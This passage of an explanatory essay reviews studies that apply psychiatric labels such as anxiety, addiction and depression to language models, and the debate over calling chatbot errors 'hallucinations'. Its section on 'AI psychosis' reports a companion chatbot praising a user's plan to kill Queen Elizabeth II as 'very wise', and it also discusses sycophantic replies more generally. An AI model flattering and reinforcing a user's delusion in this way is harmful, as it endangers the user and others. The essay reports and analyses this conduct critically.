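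ChatGPT-4o scored 26, ChatGPT-4 and Claude 25, and Gemini 1.0 16. All the models did badly on tasks that combine vision and planning, such as drawing the clock. Dayan and colleagues concluded that most of them showed signs of mild cognitive impairment. Because earlier versions tended to score lower, they also called age "a key determinant of cognitive decline" (quoted in Language Log's *Age against the machine*). The article appeared in the BMJ's Christmas issue, which is known for light-hearted research, and ends by suggesting that neurologists may soon be treating "new, virtual patients", according to BMJ Group's press release (2024). Some readers took the joke seriously. Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows* reported a concern that chatbots, like people, deteriorate with age.

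None of the tested models had declined. Gemini 1.0 would have scored about the same on the day of its release, because a model doesn't change unless its developer changes it. Similarly, an old edition of an encyclopaedia contains less than a new one, but it hasn't lost any of its contents.

The test works for people because nearly all healthy adults can do the tasks, so failing them suggests that someone has lost an ability. A model trained mostly on text may never have had that ability. The finding that these chatbots were bad at visual tasks was correct and has held up better than the diagnosis. In Google DeepMind's 2026 exam of easy questions, most wrong answers still came from misreading pictures.

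### Anxiety scores, therapy sessions and slot machines

The best-known study of emotional states in a chatbot, *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025), uses terms more carefully. In it, GPT-4 completed the part of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory that measures how anxious someone feels at the moment. This part has 20 statements, such as "I am tense", each rated from 1 to 4, so totals range from 20 to 80.

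The study used five first-person stories about traumatic events, including a car accident and a military ambush, and five relaxation exercises. Each story and exercise was about 300 words long. For every statement, software sent GPT-4 a new request that put the whole story before the statement. In the third condition, an exercise followed the story.

| Text before each statement | Average total | What such a score means in people |
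|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | No or low anxiety (20–37) |
| Traumatic story | 67.8 | High anxiety (45–80) |
| Traumatic story, then relaxation exercise | 44.4 | Border of moderate (38–44) and high |

The 25 individual scores printed for the last condition actually average 45.3, but the difference hardly matters. The stories had large effects, with scores ranging from 61.6 after the accident to 77.2 after a story about military service. The most effective exercise, which GPT-4 had written for chatbots, resulted in a score of 35.6.

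Ben-Zion and colleagues say they use "state anxiety" as a metaphor for the model's answers. People tell chatbots about distressing events, and earlier research had found that models gave more biased answers after text meant to cause anxiety. The team hoped that a relaxation exercise in the prompt would reduce this bias. But they measured only the questionnaire scores, so the study doesn't show whether the exercise improves a chatbot's answers to users. Tobias Spiller, a member of the team, nevertheless expects automated "therapeutic interventions" for AI to become a promising field, according to the University of Zurich.

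There is a simpler explanation for the scores. After reading a first-person account of an ambush, a model may rate the statement "I am tense" as the narrator would. This is extrapolation from text and requires nothing in the model that resembles anxiety.

The same doubt applies to *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), in which Afshin Khadangi and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients, asking about their early years and fears before giving them clinical questionnaires. Claude declined to play the client. Grok and Gemini described their training as a traumatic childhood with strict parents, and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all met the cut-offs used for people for several disorders. But when ChatGPT and Grok received a whole questionnaire at once, they often recognised it and gave answers with few symptoms. This fits a role played in a therapy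 scene better than a lasting condition, which should not disappear when the questions arrive together.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) tests how chatbots behave rather than how they answer a questionnaire. The chatbots played a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30 percent of the time, so on average the machine kept a tenth of the money staked. They went bankrupt much more often when they could choose the size of their bets. Part of this is arithmetic, since someone with $100 who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten losses to go broke, while someone who bets it all at once has a 70 percent chance of going broke on the first bet.

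The chatbots also gave reasons like those problem gamblers give, including some that showed an illusion of control. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) points out that half of the prompts had told the chatbots the machine might have hidden patterns. The illusion was most prominent after those prompts.

### Three criteria for a machine model of a disorder

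Schulz and Scheuber, who work in psychiatry and AI research in Germany, describe what evidence would show that a state in a machine corresponds to a process in human patients. They divide this claim into three parts and give a criterion for each.

The cause criterion requires evidence that something in the machine changed and that its history caused the change. Unlike a patient, a model can be copied exactly, so researchers can compare it with a copy that did not read the story or go through the training. They should also establish whether the change affected an ability, a behavioral tendency, or only a test score, and whether it persists in a new conversation.

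GPT-4's anxiety would not carry over to a new conversation, because the stories didn't change the network itself. A temporary state can still be useful evidence. High doses of amphetamine, for example, can cause a psychosis that resembles schizophrenia and passes within days, and some researchers have used it as a model of schizophrenia. But a state that disappears with the text that caused it can't be used to show that a treatment has a lasting effect.

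The alternatives criterion requires researchers to rule out explanations that don't involve a process models share with people. Neuropsychologists have a similar rule, because a patient can score badly on a memory test by not trying or by faking memory loss. One check is a recognition test with two options per question. Someone who guesses on 50 questions will get about 25 right, so a patient who gets only 10 right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

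The most important alternative explanation for a language model's apparent symptoms is that it is extrapolating from its training text, which includes textbooks, questionnaires and patients' own accounts. Other possible explanations are that the model has taken on a character from that text, that a test designed for people measures something else in a machine, or that an experimenter has damaged the network.

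The correspondence criterion is about which human process the machine shares, since psychiatrists often have several theories of the same disorder. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate it with learned helplessness, an animal model of depression. In the 1960s, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs inescapable shocks. Later, the dogs often failed to escape shocks they could have ended. The usual explanation was that they had learned that nothing they did made a difference. Under a rival theory, passivity is an animal's default response to prolonged shock, and learning that it has control suppresses the passivity.

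Decades of ordinary shock experiments could not show which theory was right, because both predict the same behaviour in them. In 2005 Jose Amat and colleagues silenced a region at the front of rats' brains while the rats were ending shocks by turning a wheel. If helplessness is learned, these rats had not learned it and should have behaved normally afterwards. If passivity is the default and control suppresses it through this region, they should have become passive. The next day, in a new task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control. To meet the criterion, a study of a machine needs a test on which rival theories make different predictions.

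### Predicting the scores from the text

Schulz and Scheuber also propose a test for extrapolation from text. Researchers show other language models the text that the subject read, tell them what the experiment measured, and ask them to predict the result. The predicting models should come from different developers, so that they have little in common with the subject except published writing. They predict once for a healthy adult who has read the text and once for a language model. If they correctly predict the direction and approximate size of a change, the experiment cannot distinguish an internal state from a continuation of the text.

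They tried this on the anxiety study, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. All three said they didn't know the study. When asked how a person would score, they predicted the rise after the traumatic stories, the fall after the relaxation exercises, and the size of both, but not the score for each story and exercise. When Schulz and Scheuber repeated the original experiment on these three models and GPT-4o, all four showed the rise and the fall.

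Two results did not match the forecasts. In the original study, the score had also fallen after a neutral text, a vacuum cleaner manual, but it did not in the new runs. Claude's score repeatedly fell more after the relaxation exercises than any model had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber treat this larger drop only as a reason to look inside Claude for the cause, not as evidence of anxiety.

Anyone could forecast that a person who has just survived an ambush will score high for anxiety, and nobody would conclude from this that the person is only continuing a story. Schulz and Scheuber accept that a correct forecast doesn't show that the model lacks the process either, since a model that had it would give the same answers. But for people there is other evidence, such as heart rate and avoidance of places that resemble the scene. For GPT-4 the questionnaire was the only evidence, and the forecast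 shows that the questionnaire alone can prove little.

In an experiment, Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps taught people to fear a picture of a face. One group received shocks after seeing it, another watched somebody else receive them, and a third was only told about them. All three groups sweated slightly more when they saw the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly to notice, only the first two groups reacted. A response learned from a description can therefore look the same as one learned from experience until someone finds a test that distinguishes them.

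The forecast works only when the cause is text that another model can read. If training has changed the network, researchers can use what Schulz and Scheuber call a "told copy". This is the model from before the training, with the training examples, or a description of them, in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, reading about the experience was enough to produce the behavior.

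### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber applied their criteria to 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for a machine or produced a comparable state in one. Adding up their ratings across research fields gives these totals:

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | – |
| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 contradicted, 1 not applicable |
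| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | – |

Most of the studies compared the model with an identical copy, but many recorded only a questionnaire score or a piece of text. In the 13 "contradicted" cases, the study's own data favoured an alternative explanation. Usually, a description or an instruction alone was enough to produce at least part of the effect.

None of the studies ran a forecast or a told copy, so none tested whether extrapolation from text explained its results. Extrapolation can't explain the results of nine of them, however. Six used agents that learn by trial and error, without any text. In the other three, experimenters changed a language model's internal activity while keeping the input the same. All nine studies produced real changes in machines, but the connection between those changes and any human disorder remains untested.

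Only three studies compared a psychiatric theory with its rivals, and none was conclusive. One tested two theories of disorganised speech in psychosis, and neither theory alone fitted the results. Another simulated the loss of connections between neurons as a cause of depression, but it counted the resulting symptoms instead of working out in advance where the theories' predictions would differ.

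The third was Schulz's own study of learned helplessness. He trained pairs of identical small language models that took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model in each pair could influence its rewards. That model later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. If control made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 65,000 tries. No text described the models as helpless, so the design is much closer to the animal experiments than a questionnaire is. But Schulz did not run a told copy, so the result counts as untested against extrapolation.

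Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, rated the studies using Schulz and Scheuber's rules, and no person has checked the ratings. The models classified 41 of the 43 studies the same way, but agreed less often on the alternatives criterion. The main finding depends on whether each study made a forecast, which is easy to judge.

The standard may also be too strict. If a theory of depression is well known, models will have been trained on descriptions of the behaviour it predicts, so most behavioural results that match it won't count. Schulz and Scheuber admit that their rule can discard true matches and that nobody has measured how often it does. For such theories, they favour experiments on the inside of the network.

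### Symptom networks inside language models

*Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines the models' internal workings. It draws on the network theory of psychologist Denny Borsboom, a co-author of the paper, which treats a mental disorder as a set of symptoms that keep each other going. Guilt may lead to low mood, low mood to hopelessness, and hopelessness to more guilt, so the symptoms continue after the original trigger has gone. The theory suits machines because it doesn't assume a brain or conscious experience.

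The team chose six pairs of opposite symptoms from depression and mania, such as low self-esteem and grandiosity. They used sentences labelled with these symptoms to find each symptom's pattern of internal activity in 12 open models. They could "steer" a model by adding a pattern to its activity while it wrote. A model steered towards negativity, for example, made fewer helpful choices and more aggressive ones in simulated encounters with another model.

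In the main experiment, a model answered the same 30 questions about its symptoms 50 times. When answering each question, it saw its previous answers to only the other 29. The team steered it towards one symptom for the first 25 rounds and then stopped. During steering, related symptoms also became active, and many stayed active after it ended. Depressive and manic symptoms formed separate clusters. The links between symptoms were stronger in larger models.

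The team also tested whether telling models to answer normally would correct the symptoms. They gave this instruction after prompts that activated either one symptom or several. With one symptom active, a model might reply that it doesn't experience self-esteem. With several active, it was more likely to keep calling itself unworthy. Larger models followed the instruction better overall, but having several symptoms active interfered more with their ability to follow it than it did in smaller models.

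This is much stronger evidence than a questionnaire score. The team compared steered and unsteered versions of the same model and showed that steering changed its choices, so the work does well on the cause criterion. Steering also changes the model's first answers without changing the text it reads, so extrapolation from that text can't explain the difference.

The persistence of the symptoms is less convincing. From round 26 on, the model differed from one that had never been steered only in its prompt, which contained 29 answers written during steering or soon after, so only that text could keep the symptoms going. Another model that read 29 gloomy answers would probably predict a gloomy thirtieth, but the team did not test this. Rereading its answers may be a model's version of rumination, since depressed people also dwell on their earlier thoughts, but training also teaches a language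 model to continue a text in the same tone.

Lee and colleagues call this alternative semantic coherence. They argue that it can't explain the resistance, because a prompt with one symptom is more coherent than a prompt with several and should be harder to correct. But several symptoms of depression can also be coherent, since together they describe a depressed person more fully than one does. A model playing that person would be more likely to stay in character. Lee and colleagues set aside the idea of a character as too vague to test, but Schulz and Scheuber suggest two ways to test it. Researchers could tell an unsteered copy of the model to play the character and see whether it resists in the same way, or remove the internal feature for the character and see whether the resistance goes away.

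On the correspondence criterion, the paper has a clear theory but does not compare it directly with a rival. One rival theory is that an underlying illness causes all the symptoms, as an infection causes both fever and a cough. If so, forcing one symptom on a patient should not produce the others. Symptoms did spread during steering, as the network theory predicts, but a model could have learned the connections from text whichever theory is true of patients, because people who write about guilt often write about hopelessness too. Lee and colleagues agree that the models probably learned these relations from human writing, but argue that the relations may still match those in human disorders, which researchers could check against records of how patients' symptoms change over time.

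### Testing treatments on models

The most ambitious proposal came from Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues in the Lancet Digital Health in 2026. They want to use language models as experimental systems for research on mental disorders, and to test psychological treatments on the models before trials with patients. According to Schulz and Scheuber, Wekenborg's team gave several models scenarios written to evoke emotions such as sadness and anxiety, and asked them to rate how strongly they felt each emotion. A mindfulness exercise, given as text, lowered the ratings.

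AI models are appealing subjects for psychiatric research because researchers can reset a model and run every treatment on identical copies, whereas patients differ from each other and can't repeat a treatment from the same starting point. Wekenborg and colleagues compare this to research on rodents, which can teach psychiatrists something about schizophrenia even though mice may never have delusions.

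But a language model that behaves like a patient could be imitating descriptions of patients it has read, which a mouse can't do. Wekenborg and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been following expected narratives. Their data give some reason to think so, because the exercise also cut the ratings of models that had not read an emotional scenario by more than half. This isn't decisive, since relaxation can calm people who weren't upset, but it does show that the fall in the ratings didn't depend on a state that the scenarios had produced.

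By the three criteria, the experiment provides less support than Lee and colleagues' work. Resetting the models allows a fair comparison, but the results are only ratings, and the states last only as long as the text stays in the prompt. Extrapolation could explain both the emotions and the effect of the treatment. Many theories of sadness predict a lower rating after mindfulness, so this result doesn't help to decide between them.

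Schulz and Scheuber suggest a more modest use that avoids these problems. Researchers could treat a model's response to a therapy as a forecast of how patients will respond, and compare it with the results of human trials. Language models can already predict the results of many social science experiments, and such a forecast can be accurate even if the model has no emotions. A researcher with ten versions of an exercise could use the forecasts to choose two for a trial, if earlier forecasts had been accurate. Forecasts are likely to be least reliable for new kinds of treatment, because little has been written about them.

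## What the choice of words does to people

Critics of the word "hallucination" often move from claiming that it describes chatbots wrongly to claiming that it does harm. These claims need different evidence, because the first depends on how the models work and the second on how people react to the word. "Sunrise", for example, is astronomically inaccurate but misleads nobody about when it will get light. Apart from stigma to patients, the main alleged harms are that people trust chatbots too much and blame the wrong party when something goes wrong.

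### Human-like descriptions and trust

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that human-like wording oversells AI systems and promotes misplaced trust. They object to the word "hallucinating", and even to saying that a system makes "mistakes".

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether describing a product in human-like terms changes how much people trust it. The study used eight pairs of similar fictional products, such as two drones or two shopping assistants. Each product had a plain pitch and a human-like one, in which it might "know" or "decide" things, have "neurons", or "tell" users something. For each pair, the 954 participants saw one product with a plain pitch and the other with a human-like pitch, assigned at random. They chose the product they would trust more for themselves, the one they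 thought would give better output, or both.

People favored the human-like pitches in 51.0 percent of the 4,985 choices about personal trust and 50.9 percent of the 4,968 choices about output. Neither figure differs significantly from half. The margin of error on each is about 1.4 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person made several choices, so a large average effect is unlikely. For personal assistants, people did prefer the human-like pitches in both rounds of the study, although the second round used a different kind of human-like wording.

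One weakness of the design is that participants had to choose a product even if they distrusted both. Some said they had picked the lesser evil, and one would "trust AI more to transport goods than people". The study can't show whether years of headlines that describe AI in human terms have raised trust in AI as a whole, but it doesn't support the general claim about misplaced trust that two of its authors made in 2026.

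Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger treatment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They showed 470 American adults either no video or one of three five-minute videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how much such models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, from 2.40 in the other groups. But people who had seen it trusted models' output less than those who had seen the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

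Nine months later, the team showed the videos to new participants and measured what people did as well as what they believed. The 604 participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot with prewritten answers. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about three-quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. Agreement was about 23 points lower for self-contradictory answers than for consistent ones overall, but 30 points lower among those who had seen the machine video.

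A mechanical description may therefore make people more alert to contradictions. That is useful, but most of the errors that matter here are fluent and consistent, and participants were no more likely to reject Theta's wrong answers than its right ones. The videos also differed in much more than a single word.

No published experiment seems to have compared "hallucination" directly with "error", "fabrication" or "confabulation". The closest evidence is about how the errors themselves affect trust. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 percent of participants said their experience of hallucinations had left their trust in language models unchanged, 20 percent reported a small loss and 31 percent a significant one. Some had never heard of the problem and apparently lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. The survey used only one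 name for the errors, so it can't show whether another name would have affected trust differently.

### Who gets the blame

The complaint about blame dates back to at least 1995, when the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum observed that people are quick to "blame the computer" because they treat it as more human than other objects, according to Untangled's *AI isn’t hallucinating. We are*. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that "hallucination" makes plain errors sound like quirks of the system. Pearson thinks the word excuses the technology by presenting falsehoods as exceptions to generally accurate reporting.

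Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, writes that the word excuses companies by blaming the program for a predictable failure of its design. Susanne Förster and Yarden Skop go further in *Between fact and fairy* (2025), arguing that technology companies use the metaphor to deflect responsibility. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* makes a similar point about verbs. Responsibility seems less clear when a system is said to have "decided" something than when a company is said to have configured, tested and released the system.

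A word can benefit a company without changing whom people blame. Air Canada appeared to blame its chatbot for misleading a customer, and the airline lost the case. Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Its website's chatbot had suggested that customers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare after booking, which the airline didn't allow. Moffatt claimed the $880 difference in price, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, Business Law Today reports.

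In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website, for which the airline was responsible. It called the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, "a remarkable submission".

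"Separate legal entity" was the tribunal's summary of the airline's argument, although the case is often told as the defeat of a company that blamed a machine. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that an employee represented the airline and that nobody seems to have presented evidence about how the chatbot worked. The airline's main defence was that it wasn't liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives. That would cover human staff too, so the defence didn't depend on the chatbot seeming human. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Moffatt used it in the month ChatGPT came out.

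The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a tribunal can assign responsibility without settling what to call the error. Ordinary legal tests can also favour the maker. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a case brought by the radio host Mark Walters over a ChatGPT summary with a false claim that he was accused of embezzlement. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or had acted with "actual malice", both standard tests in American defamation law.

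Outside the courts, there is some evidence that users don't treat "the AI" as a single culprit. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when considering who was responsible for an error. However, the study compared kinds of apology and did not test different names for the error.

The argument about blame is a plausible guess until someone tests it directly. A simple test would be to give several groups the same account of a chatbot's false answer, changing only whether it is called a hallucination, an error or a fabrication. Researchers could then ask who should pay compensation and record whether people check the chatbot's next answer.

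### "AI psychosis"

"AI psychosis" refers to delusions in chatbot users, not in models. The phrase has the same form as "AI hallucination", so a reader could easily take it for another fault in the software.

*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) discusses the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a character type from the Star Wars films, and talked about his plan for weeks with Sarai, a companion chatbot on the app Replika. Sarai called the plan "very wise" and told him he was well trained. On Christmas Day he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and police arrested him. An assessment found that he was psychotic, with delusions and auditory hallucinations.

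Osler argues that people and chatbots can build false beliefs together. She starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend to things outside the head. In an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up later, and they count the notebook as part of his memory. Osler replaces the notebook with a chatbot that stores past conversations. If the chatbot adds a museum that doesn't exist to a list of Otto's favourite places, and perhaps generates a picture of him there, he may "remember" visiting it. In her view, the false memory then belongs to Otto and the chatbot together.

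In Chail's case, the false belief came from the user. Sarai helped him store and develop his plan, as a diary might. It also replied like a companion who shared his view of the world, whereas a friend might have looked worried or asked questions. People often check their sense of reality against other people's, for instance by asking whether anyone else can hear a ringing noise. Osler thinks a chatbot's agreement can feel like such confirmation, even to someone who knows the chatbot isn't a person.

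Nobody can know what Chail would have done without Sarai. One can also accept that the chatbot reinforced his delusion without accepting that it was part of his thinking. Still, Osler draws attention to sycophancy, a danger that tests of factual accuracy miss. A model that never invented a fact could still produce a reply like "That's very wise," which contains no factual claim for a grader to look up.

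Osler's use of "hallucination" makes this harder to see. She uses it for false perceptions, beliefs and memories, though she acknowledges that this is loose and that her argument could be read as being about delusions alone. The narrower reading is clearer. Chail heard things that weren't there, had a false belief about who he was, and was talking to a chatbot that agreed with him. If "hallucination" covers all three, a developer that halves its model's hallucination rate will seem to have protected people like Chail, when it may have changed nothing about how the model responds to a delusion.

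### What the replacements suggest to a user

One way to judge a replacement term is to ask what a user who hears it would do differently. "Fabrication" suggests checking whether a thing exists. This is good advice for a lawyer with a list of cases, but it misses some errors. In Fan and colleagues' HalluHard test, models with web search mostly cited real papers but often credited them with claims they didn't support. A user on guard against fabrications might confirm that the paper exists without checking what it says.

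Marwala proposes "data-driven fabrication", "model confabulation" and "factual inconsistency". "Confabulation" is an odd choice for someone who objects to borrowing from psychology, since it comes from that field just as "hallucination" does. "Factual inconsistency" is less vivid but covers more, and it suggests comparing the answer with the facts.

Anna Mills, a writing instructor, and Nate Angell prefer "mirage". A mirage is a real effect of light that a camera can record, and the traveller's mistake is to conclude there is water. According to The Tech Humanist Show's *The Mirage of AI Hallucinations* (2025), the word is meant to encourage critical thinking, and the comparison fits that aim because it suggests looking more closely before relying on an answer. On an Information Labs podcast, Angell also defends having a separate word for wrong output, instead of putting everything in "one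 big undifferentiated basket". "Mirage" has this advantage over "bullshit", which Hicks and colleagues apply to both true and false output.

Anyone who rejects "hallucination" because it excuses companies has at least as much reason to worry about "mirage". Hot air causes a mirage, so no one has been negligent, and the only person to blame is the traveller who walks towards the water.

In a June 2026 newsletter, Bender and Inie proposed the term "undesirable output". It doesn't imply that the model has a mind, but it gives a user little to act on, because it covers gibberish, insults and fake citations alike. It also doesn't specify who must find the output undesirable. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated sycophantic replies more highly, even though those replies made them less willing to repair a relationship.

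Bender and Inie give more practical advice in their January article. They suggest asking what a system is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", and saying who uses it and for what. A pharmacist who asks whether a chatbot is good for checking doses has to think about what harm a wrong answer would do.

### The case for keeping "hallucination"

The word "hallucination" has the advantage that many people already understand it as a warning that a chatbot may state something false. Dictionaries include this sense, whereas people would have to learn a replacement. Metaphors also fade with use. For example, few people think of insects when a program has a bug.

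Researchers can also define a technical sense of "hallucination". *New sources of inaccuracy?* keeps "AI hallucination" as a name for a distinct kind of misinformation, produced by systems that neither understand accuracy nor intend to deceive. Its opening example shows why the definition has to be precise. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which summarises search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The claim was false, but it came from the source, so a test of faithfulness to that source could pass it. A new name wouldn't remove this ambiguity, because a "fabrication rate" would need the same decisions about which errors to include and how to treat abstentions.

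Defining "hallucination" in a paper doesn't control how the public understands it. A company can benefit from the word's suggestion of a human-like mind and fall back on the technical sense when someone objects. Assuming that models are like people may also narrow what researchers try. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) gives as examples the assumptions that models must reason in natural language and that tests designed for people are the right way to measure them. Replacing the word "hallucination" would leave these assumptions in place.

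For a single error, a plain description is more useful than any of these terms. A lawyer who reads "ChatGPT cited a court decision that doesn't exist" knows what to look up. "Air Canada's website gave the wrong refund rule" also makes clear who should fix it.
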